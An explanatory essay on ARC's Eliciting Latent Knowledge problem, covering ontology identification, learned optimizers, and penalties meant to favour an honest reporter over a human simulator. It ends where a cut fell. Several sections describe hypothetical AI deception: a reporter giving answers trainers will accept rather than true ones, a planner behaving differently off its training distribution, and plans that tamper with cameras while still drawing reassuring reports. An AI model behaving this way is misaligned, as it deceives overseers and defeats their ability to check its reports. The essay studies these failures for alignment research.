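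Even an agent that revised its physics sensibly would meet borderline cases. Arbital gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether it counts towards the amount of diamond depends on what the agent's designers wanted. The entry compares this with how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities. A complete translation of human goals would have to settle all such questions, many of which are about values. Arbital therefore suggests that researchers may need to isolate a formal part of the problem, such as how to redefine carbon in a world where it had only one isotope.

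ARC draws much the same distinction. In older discussions, researchers often wanted a translation robust enough to evaluate actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. Christiano and colleagues want correct answers only to questions that already mean something to people, and only where the answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what had happened. They explicitly set aside what they call the "other half" of ontology identification, which is how to extend a translation that already works in ordinary cases. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, decided that the difference in focus justified a new name.

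ARC mentions two other differences. It studies a predictor trained by gradient descent instead of an agent whose ontology changes as it learns, though it considers this mostly a difference in framing. It is also less inclined to assume that a trained network contains anything one would normally call a world model. The restriction to plain cases has the largest effect because it changes what counts as success. De Blanc's agent needs a value for every state of its new model, including states nobody imagined, whereas ARC's reporter may give arbitrary answers about many of those states without counting as a failure.

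### Which answers have to be right

Restricting the problem to plain cases is useful only if one can recognise them. When people see someone looking healthy on camera, they assume a simple causal story in which the person has gone on living normally and a working camera has recorded it. The same picture could have other causes. The camera might be pointing at a film, the figure might be a lifelike machine, or the person might be an actor trained to look happy. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that can distinguish the expected story from all the others. It need not explain what happened instead, and may even attribute the result to chance, as long as it doesn't report the expected story when that story is false.

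ARC tests this requirement on a chair. The AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, so nothing in its model stays the same from one minute to the next. A person asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the reporter must say yes, because "it is the same chair" is the person's explanation of why the chair looks the same. If somebody swapped the chair for an identical one at 7:05, the reporter must not say that the chair has been there all along. The same holds if somebody replaced it one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. The reporter may leave open the old philosophical puzzle of whether the result is still "the same chair", but it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

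The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later account of its research, applies this reasoning to the diamond. A thief replaces the diamond with a replica that is perfect down to the position of every atom. Normally a diamond keeps its structure because small disturbances are too weak to rearrange its atoms. The theft is an enormous disturbance, and the structure is unchanged only because somebody planned it that way. One can detect this difference without deciding whether a perfect replica is "the same diamond".

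Miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for epidemics, is an example of a mistaken human concept. In ARC's scenario, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe in miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for people falling ill together. Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to explain. The reporter does not have to teach anyone about viruses. But if a poisoner had obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten, the reporter should not call it miasma, even though the overseers might. This example is a borderline case of the narrow problem, and ARC would not accept it as a counterexample to a training strategy, because the concept of miasma is too limited for questions about it to have unambiguous answers.

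In the strawberry example, someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. It may be unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the reporter need not decide whether this is one. But it must not say that the strawberry came from a strawberry plant. It could say instead that something happened which the person would not understand. The AI might have made the plant too, so the person can also ask where the plant and its seed came from. A real strawberry's history eventually reaches a plant that was growing before the AI had done anything unusual, and that was clearly a strawberry plant.

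People can ask about an event's causes only if they have some idea of what normally causes it. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines have altered the electric field around one of his neurons. Christiano and colleagues accept "randomness" as an answer here, since people have no better explanation for why someone picks 7. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, she expects Bob to say "Paris" because he remembers it. If somebody has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that produces the word, the reporter must not say that he learned the answer at school.

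ARC argues that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. It adds that judging whether people are safe should not involve borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether they are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

A weak point in this argument is manipulation that people would not recognise. Christiano and colleagues describe a skilfully chosen ten-second advertisement that leads someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. Every plain question about those five years could have a reassuring and correct answer. ARC does not expect narrow elicitation to catch this. It hopes instead to compare many futures that look equally good to the person now, and to notice that almost none of the others end in enthusiasm for paperclips. ARC considers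 this idea plausible but far from worked out.

### What the definition leaves out

Besides learned optimizers, ARC sets aside errors in the labels and the lack of a formal account of knowledge. The two kinds of reporter fit the labels equally well even when the labels are perfect, so ARC first looks for a training method that would favor the direct translator in that case. Christiano and colleagues argue that such a method would still favor it if the labels contained some small number of mistakes, though they cannot say how many until they have the method.

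The error rate trainers can tolerate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If it needs 10,000 examples and one label in 100,000 is wrong, there is about a 90% chance that the data contain no errors. With a billion examples, trainers would need an error rate of around one in a billion to have a reasonable chance of avoiding mistakes. Labeling every example that carefully could be too expensive, but it may not be necessary. If a few wrong labels determine which reporter training produces, those labels must have an unusually strong effect on its answers in confusing cases. Trainers might be able to find them automatically, then recheck or discard them.

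Christiano and colleagues also give a reason to expect that the reporter will need a lot of data. ELK is hardest when the direct translator is complicated compared with the predictor, and a complicated reporter takes more examples to learn. The reporter could learn faster by reusing parts of the predictor, but the predictor may already contain a good model of how people think, so reusing it could favour the human simulator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, considered data quality more central to the problem than ARC does. He seemed cautiously hopeful about present-day systems, but expected that a sufficiently powerful AI would learn to predict the person who supplies the labels, including their mistakes. ARC sees this as a disagreement about which part of the same problem to work on first.

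Christiano and colleagues argue that the proposals they have examined fail whatever definition of knowledge one adopts. A strategy that failed only in cases where people argued about whether the model "really knew" would already be significant progress. Their list of signs of knowledge does not settle whether a model knew the answer, since a builder may still argue that a model showing every sign did not.

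This defence works better for rejecting strategies than for accepting one, because people can recognise a clear failure without a theory of knowledge. Anyone claiming to have solved the problem would have to say what the reporter should recover from any predictor, including a messy one in which nobody can identify the part that represents the diamond.

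## Whether solving the narrower problem would solve the whole

A training method would solve ontology identification if it produced an honest reporter for every predictor that works by inference in an unfamiliar model. But gradient descent might also produce predictors that work in other ways. The method would solve ELK as a whole only if there were a reduction, meaning a way to bring those predictors back to the case it handles.

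### What a reduction is

Problem A reduces to problem B if anyone who has a solver for B can use it to build a solver for A. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring. Somebody whose calculator can only add, subtract, halve and square can still multiply any two numbers, because

*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − *x*² − *y*²) / 2.

For 7 × 5 this gives 144 − 49 − 25 = 70, and half of 70 is 35. So multiplication is no harder than squaring, apart from a little extra arithmetic. That arithmetic has to be easy, since a reduction that itself needed a multiplication would be useless.

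Squaring is also a special case of multiplication, in which the two numbers are equal. This shows only that a calculator that can multiply can also square. Getting from squares to products requires the formula, and many special cases have no comparable formula. For example, testing whether an even number is prime is a special case of testing whether any number is prime. It is very easy, because 2 is the only even prime, but it doesn't help determine whether 91 is prime.

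A decomposition, by contrast, divides a problem into parts that all need solving. A surveyor who splits an L-shaped field into two rectangles, for example, has to measure both.

Recursion solves a problem by repeatedly reducing a large instance to smaller ones, and the base case is the simplest instance. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The base case is a single disc, which the player can move directly. To move seven discs, the player moves the top six to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the six on top of it. The player moves each stack of six by the same rule. Without that rule, a player who knows how to move one disc still doesn't know how to move seven.

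### Which way the implication runs

Since ontology identification is a special case of ELK, a solution to ELK would solve it too. Anyone who hopes to solve ELK by working on the narrower problem needs the converse to hold, so that a solution to ontology identification would also solve ELK.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have proved that solving ontology identification would solve ELK, and they describe the relation between the two problems in two ways. In the main text of their report, they "very tentatively" divide ELK into two key difficulties, ontology identification and learned optimization. On this view, solving the first would still leave the second. In an appendix, they call ontology identification the "base case" and expect a solution for learned optimizers to build on it. In that case, solving ontology identification could lead to a solution of ELK, but only with a further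 step that extends the solution to learned optimizers.

The missing premise is that, for every predictor gradient descent could produce, there is a practical way to get an honest reporter by using a solution to ontology identification, perhaps many times. This requires that every part of the predictor that holds knowledge either be a model the solution can handle or lead back to one. Training must also ensure that the system applies the solution in those places, even deep inside its computation. Finally, the chain of smaller problems must end before the method becomes impractical.

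Predictors that reason by formal logic do not contradict this premise, because ARC already counts such deduction as inference. Christiano and colleagues expect a direct translator to work even if the predictor has learned rules of thumb about which deduction to try next.

Even ordinary inference is a kind of optimization, since it searches for explanations that fit the evidence. The predictor's optimization matters here when it involves a further model that may be just as opaque, because ELK then arises again inside the predictor. Christiano and colleagues consider two such cases.

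### A predictor that trains a model of its own

Once a predictor has identified the objects in a scene, it may train a specialized model to simulate them faster. For example, if thieves send a swarm of small drones into the SmartVault, the predictor might train a small model of how the drones move and interact, then use it to complete the forecast. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues assume that such an inner model is itself a Bayes net.

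The inner model may contain the fact that the drones carry off the diamond. But the predictor builds a new inner model for every input, so the reporter cannot learn one fixed translation of the inner model's variables. The reporter has to train an inner reporter for each input, which means solving a small instance of ELK each time.

This need not require much extra computation. The predictor already solves a learning problem for every input, so if ELK adds little to the computation needed to train a model, it adds little here too. But the additions compound. If ELK adds 5% at each level, and nearly all the computation at each level goes into running the level below, two levels add about 10% and ten levels add about 63%.

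Making the outer reporter train the right kind of inner reporter is harder. The outer reporter could learn to apply a method that solves ontology identification, but it could also learn to use plain gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that does this a meta-human-simulator.

People would use the special method because they care about cases their labels don't cover, but the labels don't reflect this concern. The special method and plain gradient descent can therefore perform equally well in training, as the direct translator and the human simulator did, and plain gradient descent is simpler.

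A penalty that breaks the tie for an ordinary Bayes net may not break it here, because it would be designed to select between two ways of reading an existing model, whereas the outer reporter has to select between two ways of training something to read a model that does not exist until the input arrives.

A solution to ontology identification that relies on human effort, for instance to check answers, raises a further complication because the outer reporter cannot consult people during its computation. Christiano and colleagues say the reporter would have to learn the relevant facts about people and use a version of the method that relies on those facts instead. Unfortunately, a human simulator needs much the same facts.

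### A predictor that plans its own thinking

In the other case, the predictor uses an inner model to choose its own actions. Christiano and colleagues imagine it has a scratchpad, such as pen and paper or an external calculator. The inner model forecasts which calculations would lead to the best prediction of the video, and the predictor then does those calculations.

Here the outer training process has already produced the inner model, so the reporter does not have to handle a new one for each input. But the model's information now passes through a planner before it reaches the answers. A system that chooses calculations because it expects them to score well may choose its answers for the same reason. When asked about the diamond, it could use its inner model to work out which answer the trainers would accept, and give that answer even if the model implies that the diamond is gone.

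The calculations on the scratchpad may also build up knowledge. The predictor then has knowledge in two places, the inner model and the algorithm it runs on the scratchpad. Christiano and colleagues observe that they have then reduced ELK for the large model to "two smaller instances of ELK". This would reduce ELK to ontology identification only if every smaller instance eventually led to a model that ontology identification covers.

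The algorithm on the scratchpad could be a new AI whose design has little in common with machine learning, and the system would then face a new alignment problem. Christiano and colleagues leave this problem to future people and AI systems, who will have to align new kinds of AI in any case. They want today's methods to produce AI that is motivated to solve the problem when it arises. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that the recursion may end in a case nobody has solved, with only the hope that the AI will be motivated to solve it.

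### How training might reach the inner model

Christiano and colleagues sketch three possible repairs. They expect one approach to eventually cover both kinds of predictor, but they are not sure how to unify them.

One repair uses imitative generalization, a proposed method of searching for information that would help people make better predictions. When the predictor trains its own models, this information would include a description of where the inner training happens. People could then apply ELK to the inner model and use the results to label questions they could not otherwise answer. The outer reporter might learn from these labels to apply ELK to inner models on its own. The hope is that locating the inner training is easier than training a good inner reporter, since training the reporter requires locating the inner training anyway.

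For the predictor that plans, developers would use the search to try to learn the inner model directly, in a form that people could use. The inner model alone may be simpler and easier to find than the whole predictor, which also has to include the machinery for planning with it. A person with AI assistants would do the planning, and developers could apply ELK to the inner model as they would to any other model trained by gradient descent.

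This works only if the assisted person can use the model as effectively as the predictor's own machinery does. Otherwise the forecasts get worse and the method is no longer competitive. The last step of the version for inner training also fits a reporter to labels again, and better labels allow the reporter to learn the right procedure but do not guarantee that it will. Both versions also depend on imitative generalization, which nobody has shown to work at the required scale.

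Another repair is to ask the system for a certificate, meaning evidence that an answer is good. Suppose the solution to ELK is to choose the fastest function that answers a broad range of questions well. Evidence that a function is the fastest would then be evidence for its answers. With an inner model, the system would have to find the fastest inner reporter and supply the same kind of evidence about it.

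A realistic certificate would probably have to combine evidence from the inner and outer searches, and Christiano and colleagues do not say how to combine it. They consider the approach plausible but acknowledge "huge questions and uncertainties". One question is how anyone would check such a certificate, since it can be extremely hard to show that no faster function exists, even though it is easy to show that a given function is fast.

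The remaining option is to hope that the solution to ontology identification carries over to inner models unchanged. Christiano and colleagues call a solution that does this reflective. For example, if developers rewarded the outer reporter for relying on early stages of the predictor's computation, before the predictor has computed what the camera will show, that reporter might train inner reporters that rely on early stages of the inner model's computation.

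They don't find this particularly plausible for that rule, because training an inner reporter takes far more computation than running it once to answer a question. If training takes a million steps and answering takes a hundred, a penalty on computation will mostly affect how the system trains the inner reporter and will hardly affect which stages that reporter reads.

They also doubt that doing nothing would work for the planner. A sufficiently powerful planner can probably distinguish inputs that could have appeared in its training data from those that could not. If it reasons about how to get a good score, it may answer well on inputs that could have come from training and behave very differently on others.

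### Why ARC started with the narrower problem

Christiano and colleagues were "very uncertain" whether ontology identification represents 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If it is 5%, solving it completely would leave almost all of the work undone. Elsewhere they call it plausible that ELK for learned optimizers would be straightforward once ontology identification was solved, in which case even 50% would be too low. They did not calculate these figures, which are best read as an admission that nobody knew the answer.

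Their case for starting with ontology identification depends more on the order in which researchers can do the work than on how much of the difficulty that problem contains. To get an inner learning process to use a solution to ELK, researchers have to know what that solution looks like, because otherwise they cannot say what training should encourage the process to do. But they can study a predictor with a single fixed model without thinking about recursion.

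The history of the idea also supports the view that researchers need to solve ontology identification. Christiano began with what the report calls a more ominous failure, in which gradient descent produces a competent agent with goals of its own. Imitative generalization suggested a possible way out, which was to learn what the agent knows instead of training the agent itself. But if the agent's goal is simple in terms of its own model, such as producing certain camera readings, people given that model might be unable to use it for anything they cared about, or to tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous. Ontology identification emerged as the most obvious core difficulty for this approach. It was therefore already an obstacle to one proposed treatment of learned optimizers, though this leaves open whether solving it would be enough.

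Christiano and colleagues warn against assuming that either difficulty is solved in order to work on the other. They regard the two as kinds of counterexample with no sharp boundary between them, and they fear that treating them separately would miss important problems. Without a sharp boundary, they also find it hard to state ontology identification precisely, because nobody has a well-defined way to distinguish a predictor that learns a model and does inference in it from one that does something more complicated.

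The boundary between ontology identification and the rest of the problem is unclear in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". The report suggests that its techniques may be close to solving ontology identification, and that most of the remaining difficulty may come from learned optimization in the reporter. For example, a reporter under pressure to answer quickly might learn to translate correctly but also to look for shortcuts that sometimes give false answers. This failure can occur even when the predictor is only a Bayes net, but someone who had assumed away learned optimization would miss it.

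ARC also set learned optimizers aside. Postponing that problem did not commit ARC to believing it had a solution, which distinguishes this choice from the practice ARC warns against, though the two may look alike. Christiano and colleagues were pessimistic about the problem in practice. They thought the techniques they would use in an emergency might plausibly work for ontology identification and other straightforward cases, but expected them to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that implement learned optimization.

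### The objection that the hard part is elsewhere

A reviewer who commented under ARC's announcement recalled that people working on ELK often asked whether it tackled the core of the alignment problem. Soares argued that it did not in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, published seven months after the ARC report. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training while its alignment fails to keep up. He presents his case as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of ELK and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real ones.

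His first objection is that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent. People learn much of what they can do from culture and textbooks rather than inheriting it through genes shaped by evolution. An AI might likewise acquire abilities through its own thinking, and its developers could not easily use gradient descent to correct what went wrong in that process.

Soares also expects the AI to develop concepts that the reporter can't follow. He imagines someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution, comes to understand the visual cortex quite well, and keeps up as far as the early primates. Then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and the same tools are of little use for interpreting thoughts about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable, and something would have to keep it honest through the same transition. In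 his view, ELK avoids the hard problem by assuming that most of an AI's abilities come from "the slow grind of gradient descent".

Christiano replied that ARC does consider other sources of ability, including searches inside the model, and that none of them looked like a fatal obstacle. He thought aligning an internal search would be much like aligning gradient descent, with two additional requirements. The outer training process must reward the model for aligning the search, and an aligned search must be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively expected ARC's approaches to ontology identification to meet the first requirement if they worked at all. The second was hard to assess without a definite method.

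He considered a trickier possibility, in which patterns of activity inside a network compete and those that gain influence could dominate its behaviour, even though no part of the system had selected them for their results. Training has less control over such a process than over a deliberate search. He gave this possibility a low priority because it seemed remote from existing systems and unlikely to be the simplest case where ARC's approach would get stuck.

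Christiano answered the concern that the reporter would fall behind by saying that it would learn alongside the model. The task is to start with a good reporter, let gradient descent change the model by one small step, and find a good reporter for the updated model. This is a reasonable answer for concepts the model acquires gradually in training, but it does not cover concepts the model develops while running. Christiano recognised this when he said that the part of the objection about those concepts might simply repeat the earlier objection.

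His main complaint was that Soares had not described any particular way of thinking for which ELK would fail. Another commenter objected that finding a faithful concrete description may be the hard part, and that researchers who work only on difficulties they can already describe may therefore never reach it. Christiano answered that existing proposals fail for reasons people can describe, and that he saw no pattern of failures that only a sharp left turn would explain.

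Christiano's request for a concrete case is fair under ARC's rules, but the ARC report had already given one, a predictor that trains a new model for every input. This predictor acquires knowledge that the outer gradient descent did not put there, so a method that works only for a fixed Bayes net does not cover it. Soares gives little reason to think this case is insoluble, and Christiano gives reasons to expect a solution but no procedure for extending one from the fixed model to the new one.

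## Preferring the simpler or faster reporter

Even for a predictor with one fixed model, the direct translator and the human simulator can do equally well in training, so choosing between them takes another criterion. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked at how the two reporters work as well as at their answers. They tried penalizing a reporter for its size, for the computation it uses, and for reading results that the predictor produces late in its computation.

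The theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not rule out such penalties, because it defines an AI only by what it does in each situation, not by its size or speed. The theorem also does not establish whether a preference for small or fast reporters would select the honest one.

### How a penalty breaks a tie

Training normally minimizes the answer loss, which measures how bad people judge a reporter's answers to be and is zero for good answers. A regularizer adds a second term:

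total = answer loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Christiano and colleagues use 0.1 in their sample code. They assume the labels contain no mistakes, so both reporters have the same answer loss and training should favor the one with the lower penalty.

In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 easy cases are thefts. Suppose each reporter's total is its fraction of wrong answers plus λ times a penalty, which is 2 for the direct translator and 5 for the human simulator. With λ = 0.1, their totals are 0.2 and 0.5. The translator's total is lower than the simulator's at any positive λ, but λ can't be too large. A reporter that answers "yes" to everything has almost no penalty and is wrong only about the thefts, so its total is about 0.4. That is higher than the translator's total at λ = 0.1 but lower at λ = 1, where the translator's total is 2.

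The hard part is finding a penalty that is lower for the translator whatever the predictor looks like.

### Penalizing complexity

The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, including their concepts, the relationships among those concepts and a procedure for inference. The direct translator only needs a way to find each concept in the predictor's model, which already contains the relationships, so one might expect the translator to be simpler.

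Several ordinary training techniques favour simple models. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, and early stopping ends training before the model has fitted every detail. The sample code by Christiano and colleagues sums the squares of the reporter's parameters, though they doubt this is the most realistic measure of complexity. They don't settle on a measure because they expect the same counterexample to defeat all of them.

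The builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. The translator then has to represent only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the full human model. If one narrow reporter is trustworthy, trainers could also require a general reporter to agree with it.

The penalty would work best if a single neuron in the predictor represented whether the diamond was in the room, since a reporter that copies one neuron is very simple. Even then, another neuron might represent whether people think the diamond is there. Someone would have to tell the two neurons apart, perhaps by examining their connections to other neurons.

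The breaker's counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends on the human model, but the translator's depends on the predictor's model too. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor models solid bodies, the translator must specify which arrangements of bodies are people. If it models molecules, the translator must also specify which molecules form those bodies. The translator gets longer again if the predictor models atoms, and longer still if it models fields. The simulator stays the same size, so it eventually becomes the simpler reporter, even for this one question.

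Christiano and colleagues concede that the example is unrealistic and that the layers can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches could have the same effect, and that translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks. But the messiness of real networks could postpone the failure. As a caricature, they suggest a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work for real AIs with up to a trillion, since most of a real AI's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

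The human model may grow too. Once AI assistants have extended people's knowledge, the simulator has to imitate those better-informed people, and a larger budget for the predictor also allows more assistance. The counterexample therefore requires the translator to grow faster than the simulator.

A translator can lose this comparison even if it adds little to the size of the system. Suppose the predictor has a trillion parameters, the translator a billion and the simulator a hundred million. The translator would enlarge the system by only 0.1%, which is easily competitive, but a simplicity penalty would still select the simulator.

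### The Game of Life in detail

An appendix by Christiano and colleagues uses the Game of Life to make the counterexample more precise. Each cell in the grid has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. All other cells die or stay dead.

The predictor has learned these rules. It begins with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that contradict its observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It then uses the remaining histories to forecast what people will observe.

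People, who see only the number of live cells in each large block, explain the changing counts with a short list of objects.

| Object | Behaviour | Live cells | Origin, according to people (chance per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Changes size unpredictably | Varies | Collision of two objects |
| Stable | Motionless | Varies | Active settles down (10%) |
| A | Motionless | 4 | Decay of Active (5%) |
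| B | Shuttles to and fro | 3 | Decay of Active (3%) |
| C | Flickers | 6 to 8 | Decay of Active (1%) |
| D | Travels diagonally | 5 | Emission by Active (2%) |
| E | Travels horizontally or vertically | 13 | Emission by Active (0.1%) |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for counts that people can't explain better. The percentages are part of the human theory, since each state of the grid in the Game of Life determines the next. People make inferences much as the predictor does, but they consider possible histories of objects instead of cells.

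Every question is about the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories that contain the object's exact cell pattern at that place and time. The human simulator averages what people would infer from the counts in each history, giving more weight to the more probable histories.

For example, a block whose count stays at seven might contain an A and a B, or a single motionless pattern of seven cells, which people would call Stable. Suppose the predictor has inferred that it is the single pattern. When asked whether the block contains an A, the translator answers no. The simulator gives whatever probability people would infer from the counts, and it would give the same probability if the A were there.

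To compare the reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting the counts and checking a human history for an object both take little code and computation. Most of the translator's code and computation then goes to its list of cell patterns, and most of the simulator's goes to its theory of how objects behave. A pattern with twice as many cells takes about twice as much space to write down and twice as much computation to match against the grid. The theory grows more slowly with object size, because people can describe the movement of a huge object in much the same way as that of a small one. The appendix also assumes that people observe the world more coarsely when its objects are larger, so the work of comparing their theory with the counts also grows slowly.

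In an invented example, each of the five objects A to E has *n* cells. The translator needs one unit per cell, or 5*n* in total. The simulator needs 20,000 + 50√*n* units, of which 20,000 are for a model of human reasoning.

| Cells per object | Translator's cost | Simulator's cost | Reporter with the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 20,500 | Direct translator |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | Human simulator |
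| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 70,000 | Human simulator |

The translator and the simulator have equal penalties at about 4,700 cells. If the reporter has to answer questions about only one object, the translator's penalty is *n*, while the simulator still needs its whole theory. This only moves the crossover to about 28,400 cells.

The translator's description grows this quickly only if the patterns have no regularity. An object made of thousands of copies of one small piece would have a short description, however many cells it contained. The breaker needs only one world with large irregular objects, so the example defeats the penalty in the worst case, but it doesn't show how complicated translation would be for a real predictor.

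### Borrowing the predictor's model of people

The simulator may not need its own 20,000 units for human reasoning. A predictor that forecasts what people will do already needs a good model of them, and the reporter could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues say this reuse, called weight sharing, seems almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. If it cut the 20,000 units in the example to 500, the simulator would start to need fewer units than the other reporter at about 260 cells instead of 4,700.

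Christiano had this case in mind when he first wrote about the problem, and Yudkowsky's discussion implicitly assumes it too. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless set weight sharing aside. Developers might prevent the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, but the reporter could then learn its own, which might still be simpler than the direct translator. Preventing that would require something other than a preference for simplicity. The two kinds of simulator behave alike in most other respects, so Christiano and colleagues treat the one that learns its own model as the harder case. It is also the more general case, because it can arise even when the predictor contains no model of people.

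They also considered whether the people inside the predictor's model could make ELK easier. They were sceptical, because they expected methods that used those people to help the simulator as much as the translator.

### Penalizing computation time

The human simulator has to do inference in the human model to answer even one question, while the direct translator looks up something the predictor has already worked out. Trainers could therefore penalize or limit the time a reporter takes. The sample code by Christiano and colleagues measures this time with a clock. In practice, trainers would calculate it from the reporter's design and input, so that gradient descent can reduce it in small steps.

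At first this penalty seems to fail for the same reason as the previous one. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ variables, answering almost any question may require looking at many of them, which is slow even if each takes very little work.

But the simulator's running time can grow too, because drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence can be extremely hard. The translator can reuse the results of the difficult inference the predictor has already done to forecast the video. This advantage might increase as predictors become more capable.

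The breaker replies that the inference needed in training may not be hard enough. If exact inference in the human model were feasible, the computation it required would not depend on the predictor, and a large enough predictor would again make the translator slower than the simulator. Exact inference can't be feasible in general, since it would include breaking encryption. But if the predictor can't decode a message either, the translator has no advantage in that case. It has an advantage in cases that the predictor has solved and that the simulator could solve only with a great deal of computation.

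Which reporter is faster on average can depend on how often hard cases appear in training. Suppose the translator always takes 10 million steps, while the simulator tries every combination of the yes-or-no facts that a viewer can't observe, at one step per combination. Twenty such facts have about 1 million combinations, and 30 have about 1.07 billion. If one training case in 1,000 has 30 hidden facts and the others have 20, the simulator averages about 2.1 million steps, which is faster than the translator. If one case in 100 has 30, the simulator averages about 11.8 million steps, which is slower.

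A hybrid reporter that imitates a person in the easy cases and translates in the hard ones could be faster than both. It would average about 1.1 million steps, not counting the time needed to tell the cases apart. It could still miss a theft behind a screen, because that case may look easy to a person.

Christiano and colleagues recognized that the data must contain sufficiently hard inference problems and that direct translation must save more time than any other change to the simulator. They did not know how to construct such a dataset, but they couldn't rule out that it was possible, and they wrote that this counterexample offered "much more hope" than the earlier ones. The complexity penalty fails because of the predictor, which trainers have to take as given, whereas the time penalty fails only if the training cases are unsuitable, and trainers have some control over those. Christiano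 and colleagues thought the approach would be even more plausible if trainers also checked whether a reporter's answers to different inputs were consistent.

A penalty on time alone would also fail to exclude a reporter that stores the answers to all the training questions in a table. Such a reporter could look them up very quickly but would be useless for new questions. To exclude it, trainers would also have to penalize complexity, which makes the translator's size matter again. In a practical attempt, Christiano and colleagues would use both penalties and adjust the balance between them.

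### Penalizing dependence on late variables

The predictor first computes what will happen in the room, then uses that to predict what the camera will show. Its video forecast comes at the end of the computation, so it is the most "downstream" variable. If a reporter needs this forecast to say where the diamond is, it probably isn't translating.

Christiano and colleagues suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's intermediate results to read, then penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is similar to attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring those attached to early layers. The reporter could avoid this penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and repeating the computation itself, so trainers must penalize the reporter's own computation too.

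The sample code does this with a single penalty on running time. Its predictor turns random numbers into one possible course of events, and the reporter receives the random numbers instead of the result. The reporter therefore has to recompute any variable it uses, and later variables take longer to recompute.

Suppose a thief puts up a screen and takes the diamond at minute 10 of an hour-long video, and the screen tears at minute 50. People who watch the whole video can tell that the diamond is gone, so they label the case correctly. If the predictor simulates events in order, the direct translator can answer once the simulation reaches minute 10. The human simulator has to wait until minute 50, because before then it can't predict whether a viewer will discover the theft.

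The counterexample uses the same pressure to answer early. If simulating each further minute takes a lot of computation, the reporter benefits from searching for an argument that already settles the answer. It might run a faster, rougher simulation that sometimes predicts the outcome reliably enough to stop there. The intended reporter would say that the diamond is safe only after finding an argument that it really will be. But a reporter can often stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is safe. People's beliefs are correct in the training cases, so this shortcut causes no errors there, and it saves time whenever the belief becomes predictable before the fact does.

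Christiano and colleagues then imagine a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering is complete, it isn't yet clear whether the theft will happen, but it is clear that no viewer will believe it did. The reporter stops at this point and reports that the diamond is safe. The vault's own actions could also follow this order, because the search would favour tampering that still gets a reassuring answer from the reporter.

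### Reporters that translate and also take shortcuts

To search for arguments that the diamond is really in the room, the reporter in the robber example has to identify what a diamond in a room corresponds to in the predictor's model, so it is not a pure human simulator. The hybrid reporter, which translates only in hard cases, has to identify this too. Christiano and colleagues at first thought that the core of the problem was to find any training objective that favours direct translation. They would therefore be happy to show that the best-scoring reporter at least contained a direct translator, even if it didn't always use it. They thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to make this typical.

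If developers knew the shortcuts in advance, they could search for a translator that answers well and gets a low penalty when combined with those shortcuts. They would then remove the shortcuts, such as the rule about what people will believe in the robber example, and keep the translator.

Usually nobody will know the shortcuts, because they depend on the predictor, the human model and the data. For this case Christiano and colleagues propose imitative generalization. A person with AI assistants would do the reporter's job and be scored on giving good answers with little computation, while a search looked for information that improved the score. The search might find both a translation and a set of shortcuts. For an honest answer, the assisted person would use the translation without the shortcuts.

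This requires the search to be at least as good as gradient descent at finding ways to score well. The search must also present what it finds in a form that people can use, which may take more computation than building it directly into a reporter. And the assisted person has to recognize which part is the translation. A separate rule about what viewers will believe would be easy to discard, but the same rule could be much harder to find inside a long, unfamiliar description of a diamond.

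Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and designs if they had to rely on a powerful AI before solving these problems. They would treat a plan as problematic if any of the reporters reported tampering. They expect that a reporter that does well in training but fails later is most likely imitating people, so they would take seriously even one alarming answer that a person would not have given. This argument fails if the trainers rewarded any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

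## Checking a reporter against other predictors and other inputs

The penalties for size, running time and late variables all depend on how a reporter handles one input with one predictor. Christiano and colleagues also describe two penalties that rely on comparisons. One applies to a reporter that would still work with a different predictor, and the other to suspicious patterns in a reporter's answers to many inputs.

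### Reporters that work with too many predictors

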